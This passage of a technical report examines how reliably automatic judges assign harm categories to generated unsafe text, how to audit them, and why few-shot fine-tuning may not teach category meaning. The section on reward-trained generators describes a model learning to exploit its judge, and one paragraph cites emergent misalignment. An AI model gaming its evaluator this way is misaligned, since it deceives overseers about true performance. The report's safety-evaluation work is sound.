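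The 96% accuracy for sexual content does not rule out mistakes by GPT-4o mini. One dataset, made of captions for explicit images, supplied 55,993 of the prompts, so most of the 491 checked prompts probably came from it. Few can have come from the much smaller group labelled as discrimination in their source datasets, so GPT-4o mini could have been wrong about most of that group with little effect on the 96%. Some original labels may also describe something GPT-4o mini never saw, such as the unsafe image that the ART dataset pairs with each prompt.

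Overlap between the definitions is the most plausible main cause, given what the manual inspection found, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this. People would have to label the disputed prompts without seeing either earlier label, with the option to choose more than one category. If they mostly chose both categories, the definitions overlap. If they mostly chose discrimination alone, GPT-4o mini's label was wrong, and if they mostly chose sexual content alone, the dataset's label was wrong.

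### How far people agree

Researchers usually report agreement between labellers as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of texts on which two labellers actually agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they usually do. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Krippendorff's alpha is interpreted similarly and also works with more than two labellers.

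Some safety datasets report high agreement on category, but their annotators had an easier task than choosing a category themselves. For *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, two people labelled each of 500 prompts. They agreed on 91.0% to 94.4% of the prompts, depending on the question, with kappas between 0.820 and 0.888. For the category question, they only confirmed or rejected a category that had already been proposed. Two people who would have chosen different categories on their own may both accept a plausible suggestion. Because of this agreement, the project used a single annotator for each of the remaining 10,254 prompts.

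Agreement can be far lower on subtler harms. In *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, annotators disagreed about whether a model's response was harmful in 143 of 525 cases, and the average kappa was 0.31. Kappa was 0.09 for responses in the category "pity" and 0.18 for "erasure", while physical harm and stereotyping had the highest agreement. The annotators judged whether a response was harmful, not which category it belonged to, but fidelity requires both judgments because a harmless text belongs in no harm category. Annotators tended to give their highest harm ratings to the categories closest to their own experience of disability, so careless labelling probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

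*HINTBench* (2026) measured how much accuracy falls when a judge must name the type of problem as well as find it. The problems were faults in the actions of AI agents, such as departures from a goal or a procedure, so the results are only an analogy for harm categories. People had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 89.6% for finding the faults and 73.2% when they also had to name the type. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 58.2% to 36.1%.

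A single reference label can also hide disagreement among annotators. In *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training guard models (models that screen text for safety), annotators could give one text several harm categories. The category with the most votes became the primary one, and ties were broken at random. If a tenth of the texts had two-way ties, even a perfect judge would disagree with about 5% of the primary labels, because it could not predict the random choices.

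### Category-level accuracy of current judges

da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, measured accuracy by category for Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, which has since released a fourth version. They used 1,176 public prompts from *AILuminate* and merged its 12 categories into seven. The two versions of the guard have 8 billion and 1 billion parameters.

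| Category | Prompts | F1, 8 billion | F1, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 200 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Sexual content | 300 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Hate and defamation | 200 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Harmful advice | 76 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Sensitive information | 200 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Illicit acts | 100 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The average for the larger version is 0.556, with a 95% interval of 0.524 to 0.586. On a wider set of 5,761 harmful prompts, this version flagged 73.6% as harmful in any category. When it missed a prompt's category, it most often labelled the prompt safe rather than assigning it to a neighbouring category. In a matrix of requested and judged categories, such errors would put texts that match the requested category in the harmless column, lowering the measured fidelity and harm rate.

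da Cruz Filho and colleagues also trained several much smaller models and found that they were weak on the same categories. They conclude that the category definitions limit accuracy more than the size of the model does. But the small models learned from labels that the larger Llama Guard had produced, so they may simply have inherited its weaknesses. The team also never had people check how it mapped the benchmark's categories onto its own seven. A mistake there would lower every model's score.

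Newer judges do better on *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of images and conversations about them with 15 harm categories. On 3,900 examples, the team's own guard chose the right category 76.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 73.3%, compared with about 7% for random guessing. Both had an advantage over an outside judge, because the guard had trained on data labelled by the same process and GPT-5.4 was one of the two models that assigned categories to the dataset's images. Human reviewers checked 4,500 instances and considered 94.3% of them correct.

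Scores are much lower when a judge must get several decisions right at once. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two models that label text according to a written policy. In an internal test, OpenAI gave each model several policies together and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference label for every policy. The larger safeguard model was correct on 46.3% of the texts, gpt-5-thinking on 43.2% and an internal OpenAI model on 52.2%. On two public moderation datasets, the same three models had F1 scores between 79% and 83%.

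An all-or-nothing score can be low even if each decision is usually right. If a judge is right 95% of the time on each of 14 policies and its errors are independent, it would get all 14 right for 49% of texts. OpenAI does not report how many policies it used, so readers can't convert the 46.3% into an accuracy per category.

Even on the simpler question of whether a text is safe, judges are more reliable for some kinds of harm than for others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six language-model judges the answers to about 350 prompts, in English and in five translations. The judges were more consistent about violence and other overt harms than about advice in regulated fields such as finance. Translating or paraphrasing an answer could change their verdicts.

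High raw agreement hid some of this inconsistency. When judging whether the advice answers were safe, Command-A agreed with itself across languages 98.7% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09. It gave nearly every answer the same verdict, so it would have agreed with itself almost as often by chance. GPT-4o mini, which had written all the answers, gave every advice answer the same safety verdict in every language.

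Guard models also disagree with one another. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests language models that answer from retrieved documents, compared the verdicts of LlamaGuard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma. Agreement (kappa) was 0.66 between LlamaGuard and WildGuard, and 0.47 or 0.48 for the other two pairs.

### Where the errors come from

A judge trained on one taxonomy may categorize texts differently from the team using the judge. Suppose a team counts identity theft as a privacy violation, but its judge was trained to label it as fraud. If 30 of 100 texts requested as privacy violations involve identity theft, measured fidelity can't exceed 70%, even if every text is what the team wanted.

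Some disagreement between guards appears to come from different standards. Wang and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict the verdicts of three existing guards from the internal representation of their own guard. With their largest model, the predictions matched each guard's verdicts more than 80% of the time, with kappas between 0.62 and 0.77. Each guard's verdicts would be much harder to predict if the guards differed only through random error.

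Translating between taxonomies also loses information. When da Cruz Filho and colleagues converted their benchmark labels to seven categories, 441 of 6,802 prompts had labels with no counterpart. Llama Guard often failed to flag text in a synthetic collection of personal information, so they added the sensitive-information label to all 1,711 rows themselves. Of the 25,997 unsafe labels that Llama Guard produced for the commercially usable part of their training data, only 13 named two categories. When a text fits both the requested category and another, a judge that almost always names one category will sometimes name the other and count the text as a miss.

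A judge such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which accepts a written policy, lets a team supply its own definitions. However, OpenAI notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can perform better.

A judge can also rely on keywords, and a test that contains only harmful text may not reveal this. da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the frequency of words and short sequences of letters. On the 1,176 harmful prompts, its average F1 was 0.529, close to the larger Llama Guard's 0.556, and the intervals overlapped. On 600 harmless prompts, many of which resembled violations, the simple classifier flagged 25.2% as harmful, while Llama Guard flagged 4.8%. If a generator writes warnings to customers, or other harmless texts full of words associated with fraud, a keyword-based judge may count them as successful examples of fraud. It may also reject real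 examples that avoid the usual words.

Using one judge for several tasks can hide its mistakes. For *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), Chu, Qu and colleagues had a language model write 2,500 texts across ten harm categories. They kept only the 1,357 that OpenAI's moderation system judged harmful, and later used the same system to judge how other models responded to these texts.

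Two people checked the system's work by labelling 400 of the retained texts as harmful or not. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.90. After discussing their differences, they considered all 400 harmful and agreed with the system's categories. This is good evidence that the retained texts were suitable, but they did not check the 1,143 rejected texts, so we can't tell how many harmful ones the system missed.

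If a team filters generated texts with a judge and then measures fidelity with the same judge, the result is 100% by construction. The true fidelity of the retained texts is

θ′ = sθ / [ sθ + f(1 − θ) ]

where θ is the true fidelity before filtering, s the judge's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. With s = 90% and f = 10%, a generator with 75% fidelity yields a filtered set with 96%, while one with 20% fidelity yields 69%. The judge reports 100% in both cases. Correcting that score with the judge's original error rates gives an impossible 112.5%, because every retained text has passed the judge, including the mistakes.

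The problem is worse when the judge also supplies the training reward, as it did in at least one red-teaming study. Training with a reward makes the generator produce more of whatever the judge accepts, while a filter can only select from what the generator already writes. In an invented example, a generator writes 200 texts before training, of which 100 are in the requested category. The judge accepts 90 of those and 10 of the others, so measured fidelity is 50%, the same as true fidelity. After training, the judge accepts 190 of 200 new texts, but people find that only 130 are in the requested category. Measured fidelity has risen by 45 points and true fidelity by 15. At least 60 of the 70 off-target texts now pass the judge, compared with 10 of 100 before training.

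### How to audit a judge

An audit compares the judge's decisions with people's on a sample of the generator's own texts. The sample should be stratified by requested category, with a set number of texts drawn from each, so that rare categories are included. Within each category, the team should sample accepted and rejected texts separately, because a sample of only accepted texts would miss those the judge wrongly rejected.

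*DANGERLENS* (2026), a study of dangerous content in the internal representations of language models, covers part of this design. One annotator rated 700 pairs of prompts and candidate terms across eight kinds of hazard, and a second independently rated 100 of them. The main annotator confirmed 107 of 110 terms to which the judge had given its highest score (97.3%, Wilson interval 92.3% to 99.1%). This estimates the precision of the highest score but does not show how many hazardous terms the judge scored lower.

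Suppose a team requests 1,000 examples of fraud, and its judge accepts 800 and rejects 200. People label 100 texts from each group and find that 92 of the accepted texts and 30 of the rejected ones are fraud. The team has to weight these results by the size of each group:

θ = 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 79.6%

The counts imply that the judge accepted about 64 of the 204 texts that were not fraud, a false-positive rate of 31%. Its own figure of 80% still appears almost perfect because its false positives and false negatives happened to cancel. They might not cancel for another generator.

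The people who label the sample should see the text and the category definitions, but not the request, the judge's label or the name of the generator. They should choose the category themselves and be allowed to choose several or none. In Bavalatti and colleagues' check, the checker instead saw a label and decided whether it was correct. That makes it easy to accept a label that is merely defensible, so the accuracies in their table may be too high.

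At least two people should label part of the sample, and the team should report their agreement by category. Low agreement in one category is a reason to revise its definition before concluding that the judge is at fault. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the judge's accuracy. If people confirm 80% of the judge's labels in a category, the Wilson interval is 63% to 90% with 30 texts and 71% to 87% with 100. At 100 texts per category, a taxonomy with 14 categories requires 1,400 human decisions before any double labelling.

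People can't label everything, so the audit should include a second automatic judge that the team has not used to filter data, supply rewards or choose between versions of the generator. If the generator improves greatly after training according to the first judge's labels but hardly at all according to the second's, it has probably learned to exploit the first judge. Agreement between the judges is weaker evidence that the gain is real, particularly if one was trained on the other's labels, as da Cruz Filho and colleagues' small models were on Llama Guard's. People therefore need to check the second judge's labels too.

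The team should publish a confusion matrix with the human category in the rows and the judge's category in the columns, including a column for texts judged harmless. *HINTBench* publishes similar matrices, with a column for missed faults. They show that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 misclassified about 16% of procedural violations as goal violations, which an overall accuracy figure would hide. Those matrices give row percentages, but the team should publish counts too, so that readers can calculate intervals and combine overlapping categories.

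### Whether a biased judge can still rank generators

A team that only wants to choose the better of two generators does not need an accurate score if the judge has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate for both and accepts on-category texts more often than off-category ones. The judge's errors then shrink the difference between the two scores but keep their order, apart from sampling error. *DisaBench* offers some support for relying on the order. Its four annotators differed in how severely they rated prompts, with median ratings from 2 to 4, but they ranked the harm categories almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99.

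The order can reverse when the generators make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose generator A has a true fidelity of 70% and its misses are harmless, while generator B has a true fidelity of 65% and its misses belong to neighbouring categories. The judge accepts 90% of correct texts from either generator, 1% of A's misses and 30% of B's. The observed scores are

A: 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 0.30 = 63.3%

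B: 0.90 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.35 = 69.0%

The worse generator wins by almost six points. With equal sensitivity, this happens whenever B's extra false acceptances outweigh A's extra correct ones:

f_B(1 − θ_B) − f_A(1 − θ_A) > s(θ_A − θ_B)

A generator trained with the judge's reward is especially likely to meet this condition, because training has favoured the mistakes the judge accepts. That judge's scores are therefore an unreliable way to compare it with an untrained generator, even if the judge ranked untrained generators correctly.

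Averaging over categories can also rank two generators in the wrong order if the judge is stricter about some categories than others. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, ShieldGemma flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks and financial crimes than the other guards, but flagged chemical and radiological weapons more often. As a hypothetical example, a judge might recognise 50% of fraud texts and 95% of violent ones, with no false positives. Generator A has a fidelity of 90% for fraud and 60% for violence, so its true average is 75%. Generator B has 50% and 90%, for an average of 70%. The judge gives A an average of 51% and B an average of 55%. It still ranks them correctly within each category, so comparing the generators one category at a time avoids this error.

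## Why training on few examples can miss the category: the theoretical argument

A generator that often writes texts in the wrong category can be fine-tuned on seed examples, each labelled with its category, to reduce these errors. This may teach it to write like the seeds without teaching it what the labels mean, because the category accounts for only a small part of the training loss. The main objection to this argument is that pretraining may already have taught the model what "fraud" means, so that it needs only a few examples to start using what it learned.

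### How much of the loss depends on the category

Supervised fine-tuning lowers the loss, which is the average of −log p(x | c) over the training texts. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits). Bayes' rule splits the log-probability of each text into two terms:

log p(x | c) = log p(x) + log [ p(c | x) / p(c) ]

The first term is the log-probability of the text with no category specified. It covers grammar, length, tone and the general character of harmful text. The second term measures how much the text raises the probability of its category. If a model ignores the label, p(c | x) equals p(c) and the second term is zero.

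Over the true distribution of texts, the average of the second term is the mutual information between text and category:

I(X; C) = H(C) − H(C | X)

The entropy H(C) is the uncertainty about the category before anyone reads the text, and H(C | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. H(C | X) can't be negative, so the mutual information can't exceed H(C), which is at most log K for K categories. A model with imperfect probabilities gains less than the mutual information, and one that confidently confuses categories can have a higher loss than if it had ignored the label.

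This calculation is an illustration with assumed values, not a published result. A text of 60 tokens, at 3 nats per token, has a total loss of 180 nats. If there are 14 equally common categories, the category can contribute at most log 14 = 2.64 nats of that loss, or 1.5%.

Three nats per token is plausible for a small model. *Tuning Language Models as Training Data Generators for Augmentation-Enhanced Few-Shot Learning* (Meng, Michalski and colleagues, 2022) reports results for a 1.6-billion-parameter generator that correspond to 1.6 to 4.5 nats per token, depending on the task. At 1 nat per token, which a stronger model might reach, the category's share would be up to 4.4%. A finer taxonomy raises the limit slowly. With 854 categories, the limit is 6.75 nats, or 3.8% of 180 nats.

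Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, made the same argument about image generators. They split the loss in this way and noted that ignoring the class completely adds only log C to the loss for C classes, which is negligible next to the loss for the whole image. They then trained generators on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used them as classifiers by checking which class made each image most probable. After ordinary training, the generator chose the right class 56.8% of the time, with a loss of 3.47 bits per dimension. Adding a classification term to the training raised accuracy to 83.2% but also raised the loss slightly, to 3.54, so the generator with the lower loss was much worse at telling the classes apart.

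A model can learn a category even when the category accounts for only a small share of the loss. In *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016), the label was one of 1,000 classes and provided only about 0.003 bits per pixel. Including it hardly changed the likelihood, yet the generated images clearly differed by class. That model had roughly 1,000 images per class, and a weak signal can add up over that many examples. The argument about harm categories therefore requires both that the category's share of the loss is small and that there are few examples.

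### What the model can learn while ignoring the label

Suppose a team has 30 seeds in each of 14 categories. The generator can learn what the collection has in common from all 420 seeds, but it can learn what any one category is like from only 30. If learning the common style lowers the loss from 3 nats per token to 2.5, the loss on a 60-token text falls by 30 nats. That is over 11 times the most that learning the categories could lower it, which is ln 14, or about 2.6 nats per text on average.

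Learning the common style can still raise measured fidelity, because fidelity is the harm rate multiplied by the share of harmful texts that are in the requested category. For example, if training raises the harm rate from 40% to 95% while that share stays at 20%, fidelity rises from 8% to 19%, even though the generator follows its labels no better than before.

Training a generator on one category, such as fraud, might also make it more likely to write other kinds of harmful text. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) studies how narrow fine-tuning can make a model misbehave on a broad range of questions. The paper did not test category-conditioned generation, but a similar effect could occur there.

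A falling loss is therefore weak evidence of adherence, even on texts held out from training. If the loss per text has a standard deviation of 40 nats, the average over 30 held-out texts has a standard error of about 7 nats, well above the category's maximum contribution of 2.64 nats. A better test is to calculate the probability of the same text under each of the 14 labels. The general difficulty of the text cancels out, and Bayes' rule turns the 14 results into p(c | x). This shows whether the label affects the model's predictions on real texts, but the team still needs a judge to assess the text it generates.

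Meng and colleagues ran this test token by token while training generators on 16 examples per label. On MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the generators could get worse at distinguishing the labels as training continued. They suggest that patterns common to all labels, such as the phrase "the movie" in film reviews, dominate the examples and make the generators for different labels become more alike.

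### Accidental features and memorization

A generator that learns to use the label may still link it to the wrong feature, because any feature that predicts the category in the seeds can increase the second term. If all 30 fraud seeds are short posts about bank cards from one forum, the generator may learn to associate "fraud" with short posts, posts about bank cards or posts in that forum's style. If it learns only the length, it will write short texts of any kind. A generator that learns only the topic may have high fidelity but leave out most kinds of fraud.

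In a very small sample, many features appear in every example by chance. A feature found in half of all texts has a 1 in 32 chance of appearing in all of five randomly chosen seed examples. Out of 1,000 independent features like this, about 31 would appear in all five. With 30 seeds, the probability falls to about one in a billion, but this assumes that the seeds are independent. Seeds from a single source can all share its peculiarities, no matter how many seeds there are.

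In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) found a related shortcut in models trained to follow instructions. When they reduced the task definitions to a list of possible outputs, the trained models did about as well as with the full definitions. When training data was scarce, instruction tuning reached 43% on classification tasks, compared with 42.6% for random guessing and 30% for the untuned model. Most of the apparent gain may therefore have come from learning which answers were allowed.

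The generator can also memorize the seeds if it trains on them repeatedly. A generator that has memorized all 420 and ignores the label can assign each a probability of 1/420, which lowers its loss on each from 180 nats to log 420 = 6.04, a reduction of about 174. Using the label to narrow the choice to 30 seeds lowers the loss to log 30 = 3.40, a further reduction of only 2.64 nats, the same as before. Even with perfect fidelity, such a generator would only reproduce texts that the team already has.

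Separate generators for each category can overfit too. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021) reports that, on a dataset with ten classes of images, training one model per class was unstable and led to considerable overfitting. It uses a single shared model with a class label instead.

### Giving more weight to informative tokens

Meng and colleagues changed the training so that tokens that distinguish the labels count for more. In a film review, the last word may decide whether the opinion is positive, while "the movie" reveals nothing about it. Their weighted loss for a text with label c is

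−Σⱼ wⱼ log p(xⱼ | x₁ … xⱼ₋₁, c)

where wⱼ is the weight of token j. To find useful weights, they measure how strongly each token points to its label:

rⱼ = p(xⱼ | x₁ … xⱼ₋₁, c) / Σ_c′ p(xⱼ | x₁ … xⱼ₋₁, c′)

The denominator sums over all the labels. With two labels, r is 0.5 for a token equally likely under both, and close to 1 for a token likely only under the right label.

A small extra network sets the weights. At each step, the procedure makes a trial update to the generator, adjusts the weights so that the updated generator would have a higher average r, and then makes the real update with the new weights. The generator never trains on r directly, which helps it keep writing fluent text.

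Meng and colleagues checked the generated texts using classifiers trained on each task's full dataset. The table shows how often the classifier's label matched the intended one.

| Task | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss plus a term for r | Weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 91.5% | 92.0% | 93.2% |
| Paraphrased sentences | 87.6% | 86.3% | 90.5% |
| Duplicate questions | 87.5% | 87.3% | 89.5% |
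| Entailment, two labels | 82.9% | 82.8% | 83.4% |
| Entailment, three labels (MNLI) | 69.4% | 70.2% | 72.3% |
| Grammatical acceptability | 59.1% | 59.2% | 60.7% |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | 57.0% | 57.2% | 60.1% |

Weighting improved fidelity on every task, but only by 0.5 to 3.1 points. Adding r directly to the loss helped less and made the generator worse at predicting real text on all seven tasks. Fidelity varied much more between tasks than it did with either change. With the same loss and number of examples per label, it was 91.5% for sentiment but only 57% for whether a sentence answers a question, where chance is 50%. Models also learn sentiment well during pretraining, so the loss is probably not the main reason for these differences.

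Preference training approaches the same problem differently, since both texts in a pair can have the same style and differ only in category.

### Strengthening the category during generation

Classifier-free guidance increases the second term when the generator writes, without any further training. In logarithms, the formula that Sanchez and colleagues use for a whole text becomes

log p̂(x | c) = log p(x) + γ log [ p(c | x) / p(c) ] + constant

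This is the earlier decomposition with the category term multiplied by the guidance strength γ. In practice, the procedure applies guidance to one token at a time:

log p̂(xᵢ) = log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) + γ [ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, c) − log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ] + constant

Suppose a word has a probability of 2% without the category and 4% with it. At γ = 3, guidance multiplies the 2% by 2³, giving 16% before the procedure rescales all the probabilities so they add up to one. A word equally likely in both cases keeps its original probability before rescaling. Because the rescaling happens at every token, the result only approximates the formula for the whole text.

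Too much guidance can make the text worse. When Sanchez and colleagues had models solve math problems step by step, weak guidance improved accuracy, but strong guidance led to more wrong answers, even though the answers were still in the right format.

Ordinary guidance strengthens everything that the request changes, which for a harm category may include harmfulness in general. Sanchez and colleagues also describe negative prompting, which replaces the unconditional prediction with one conditioned on something to avoid. A team that wants fraud rather than privacy violations could use "privacy" as the negative prompt. What the two categories share would then largely cancel, so guidance would mainly strengthen what distinguishes fraud from privacy violations.

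*CorrSynth* (Kowshik, Divekar and Malik, 2024) found that the effect of guidance fades as the text grows, because both predictions continue from the same partly written text. The limit on mutual information helps explain this. With 14 categories, all the tokens together can carry at most 2.64 nats of information about the category on average, so if the opening makes the category obvious, the label adds almost no information about the later tokens.

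Kowshik and colleagues make the contrast last by generating several texts at once and steering each away from the others. With the language model Phi-3 Mini as the generator, this raised the average accuracy of classifiers trained on the generated texts from 76.8% to 82.1%. But a version that contrasted only texts of the same category reached 81.9%, so most of the gain seems to come from greater variety rather than better separation of the categories. Kowshik and colleagues did not measure how often the texts matched their labels, because easy examples can inflate that score.

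Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation*, found a comparable imbalance in models that generate images token by token. The most likely tokens were largely the same with and without the prompt, and mostly repeated earlier tokens. Always choosing the most likely token produced images of nearly a single colour. The texture was in the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt. Texture is not a category, but it was similarly hidden by what all outputs share.

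### What a pretrained model already knows

The argument so far assumes that the generator must learn the label's meaning from the seeds. *LIMA* (2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use. The project trained a model on only 1,000 prompts and responses. If the hypothesis applies to harm categories, a few seeds could be enough to show the generator what kind of output to write, because it would already have learned the meaning of "fraud" in pretraining.

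The strongest evidence for this comes from *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which trained Llama 2 7B on the 1,030 responses in the LIMA training data without the instructions they answered. The model's answers still won 43.3% of comparisons with those of a model trained on both instructions and responses, where 50% would mean equal quality. Without any fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B won only 2.4%.

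Hewitt and colleagues also tested whether models gave the right response a higher probability than a response to some other instruction. Llama 2 did this 80.4% of the time before any fine-tuning and 77.4% afterwards. The model already linked requests to responses before fine-tuning, but it gave other kinds of text a higher probability than either response. Training on responses alone therefore improved the first term of the decomposition, and the model already had much of the second. If the same were true of a generator for harm categories, the category's small share of the loss would not matter.

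Harm categories are harder to tell apart, however. Fraud and privacy violations, for example, are much more alike than a recipe and the answer to an unrelated question. Even with the recipes, the models ranked the wrong response higher about a fifth of the time.

Later tests also limit the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on either 1,000 examples from LIMA or 1,000 examples of a particular task. LIMA's general examples of style were not enough for mathematics and multi-step reasoning, where the task-specific examples gave much better results.

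Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task. Their measure was the length of the shortest program they could find that used the model to reach a given score, including any training examples or new weights the program needed. Programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong results on some tasks. But models with only pretraining needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best results, while models with further training needed far less. A model can therefore have relevant knowledge that a small amount of data will not bring out.

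By the same measure, 30 seeds at 180 nats each contain about one kilobyte. The comparison suggests that the generator's earlier training could matter more than a few extra seeds. It does not prove that 30 seeds are too few, because the program lengths are upper limits and none of the tasks involved harm categories.

### Where the two accounts make different predictions

A team can test whether adherence comes mainly from prior knowledge or from the seeds by changing the labels or leaving them out.

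| Change | If adherence comes from prior knowledge | If the seeds must teach it |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary codes replace the category names | Fidelity falls towards chance | Fidelity hardly changes, and stays low with few seeds |
| A familiar name gets a new definition, with seeds to match | Texts follow the usual meaning | Texts follow the new definition as well as they would the old one |
| Training omits the labels, but requests still name the category | Fidelity improves about as much as with labels | Only the harm rate improves |

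Most of the available evidence on names and definitions comes from tasks in which a model chooses a label or answers a question. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) compared meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food" with arbitrary symbols, using twelve examples of each class in the prompt. The models learned to use the symbols from the examples, but the margin in favour of the right label was three times as large with the meaningful words.

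New definitions are common in research and moderation. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) points out that one label, such as "protest", can have several written definitions, and the model has to follow the one it receives. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested whether models do this by swapping the definitions among the labels in three collections of political texts. A model that follows the definitions should change its answers accordingly. On reports of protests, Mistral 7B followed the new definition for 10.8% of texts and kept the original label for 55.8%. On sentences from party programmes, the figures were 3.2% and 30.3%.

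Mishra and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on human-labelled texts with the original labels, and repeated the test. Agreement with the original labels rose by 5 to 29 points in all six combinations of model and dataset. Agreement with the new definitions rose reliably in only one, by 2 points, and fell in two. One would expect this if training strengthens the link between a name and its usual meaning without teaching the model to read definitions. But the training texts all supported the original meanings, so the experiment does not show what happens when the seeds match the new definition. When the team put examples whose labels matched the new definitions in the prompt, the models followed those definitions much more often.

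Stronger models can be far better than weaker ones at following a definition stated in the prompt. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested 1,244 short questions in which a word or symbol had a new meaning. When the prompt stated that meaning, GPT-6 Astra followed it 99.8% of the time, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so only 63% of the time. Without the definition, GPT-6 Astra used the usual meaning on about 98% of the questions. A team with its own definition of "privacy" should therefore include it in every request, even when using a strong model.

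An unfamiliar name may also be safer than a familiar one with a new meaning. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) describes an earlier test in which Google's PaLM-540B had more difficulty with new definitions of familiar words than with invented words. A team with an unusual definition of "privacy" might therefore get better results from a new label with a full definition, because the label has no usual meaning to override. If a category has its ordinary meaning, replacing its name with a new label would discard useful knowledge.

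## Experiments on the number of examples and the length of training

Few experiments measure how fidelity changes with more seed examples or longer training. Most report only the accuracy of a classifier trained on the generated texts, which depends on other things besides fidelity. The studies that did check whether the texts matched their labels mostly used small models from before 2023. A limited search found no study that varied both the number of examples and the length of training for harm categories.

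### GPT-2 with ten examples per class

Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models on 10 examples per class, with the class name in front of each text. They produced one new text for every seed and repeated the procedure 15 times with different seeds. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, wrote a continuation of the class name and the first three words of a seed. The other models, BART and BERT, filled gaps in a seed. The table shows the models' fidelity scores, measured with a classifier.

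| Method | Film reviews | Voice commands | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, continuing a text | 68.3% | 92.5% | 60.8% |
| BART, filling longer gaps in a seed | 90.7% | 93.0% | 80.2% |
| BERT, replacing words in a seed | 96.7% | 97.8% | 94.3% |
| Random word edits to a seed, with no label | 95.0% | 97.1% | 87.2% |
| Guessing | 50% | 14% | 17% |

Random edits use no label, yet 87% to 97% of the edited texts kept their class. BERT's high scores may therefore come mostly from the seeds it altered. GPT-2's scores are better evidence of whether a model follows a label, although GPT-2 was given more than the label. It had trouble staying in the class when given only the class name, so Kumar and colleagues added the three opening words. The opening of a voice command often reveals what the speaker wants, which may explain why GPT-2 did so much better on that task.

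If the scores pool all 15 repetitions, the figure for film reviews is based on 300 texts and has a 95% interval of about 63% to 73%. Roughly three in ten reviews would then have had the wrong sentiment, in a task with only two classes.

Kumar and colleagues also tried 50 examples per class, but for this setting they report only the accuracy of classifiers trained on the real and generated texts together. With 10 examples, adding GPT-2's texts raised accuracy on all three tasks. With 50, it lowered accuracy from 78.6% to 74.9% on film reviews, from 91.0% to 88.9% on voice commands and from 71.7% to 51.4% on questions. Wrong labels probably reduce accuracy more once the real examples can train a decent classifier on their own. Without fidelity scores at 50 examples, we can't tell whether GPT-2 followed the label better than it did with 10.

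Kumar and colleagues found that BERT trained much faster when the category names were words it already knew. With ordinary words as labels, training converged in fewer than eight epochs (complete passes through the examples). When they instead added each category name to BERT's vocabulary as a new token with random starting weights, training took more than 100 epochs, even at a higher learning rate. Fidelity was only one to three points lower with the new tokens, but it would probably have been high in either case because BERT started from existing seeds.

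### One generator for each label

Other GPT-2 studies trained a separate generator for each class. *Guiding Generative Language Models for Data Augmentation in Few-Shot Text Classification* (Edwards, Ushio and colleagues, 2021) compared three versions of GPT-2: one without fine-tuning, one fine-tuned on a whole dataset without labels, and a set of models each fine-tuned on one class. Fine-tuning lasted four epochs. Each version generated text by continuing from labelled seeds, and the classifier trained on 5 or 10 real texts per class plus the generated ones.

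On posts from internet newsgroups, the classifier's micro-averaged F1 was 0.509 when it was trained on five real texts per class. Adding five generated texts per class raised it to 0.539 when they came from the untuned model, 0.526 when they came from the model trained on the whole dataset, and 0.609 when they came from a separate model for each class. Adding five more real texts per class raised it to 0.601. Edwards and colleagues conclude that separate models preserve the label better, but they infer this from the classifier's performance and did not measure how many generated texts had the right label.

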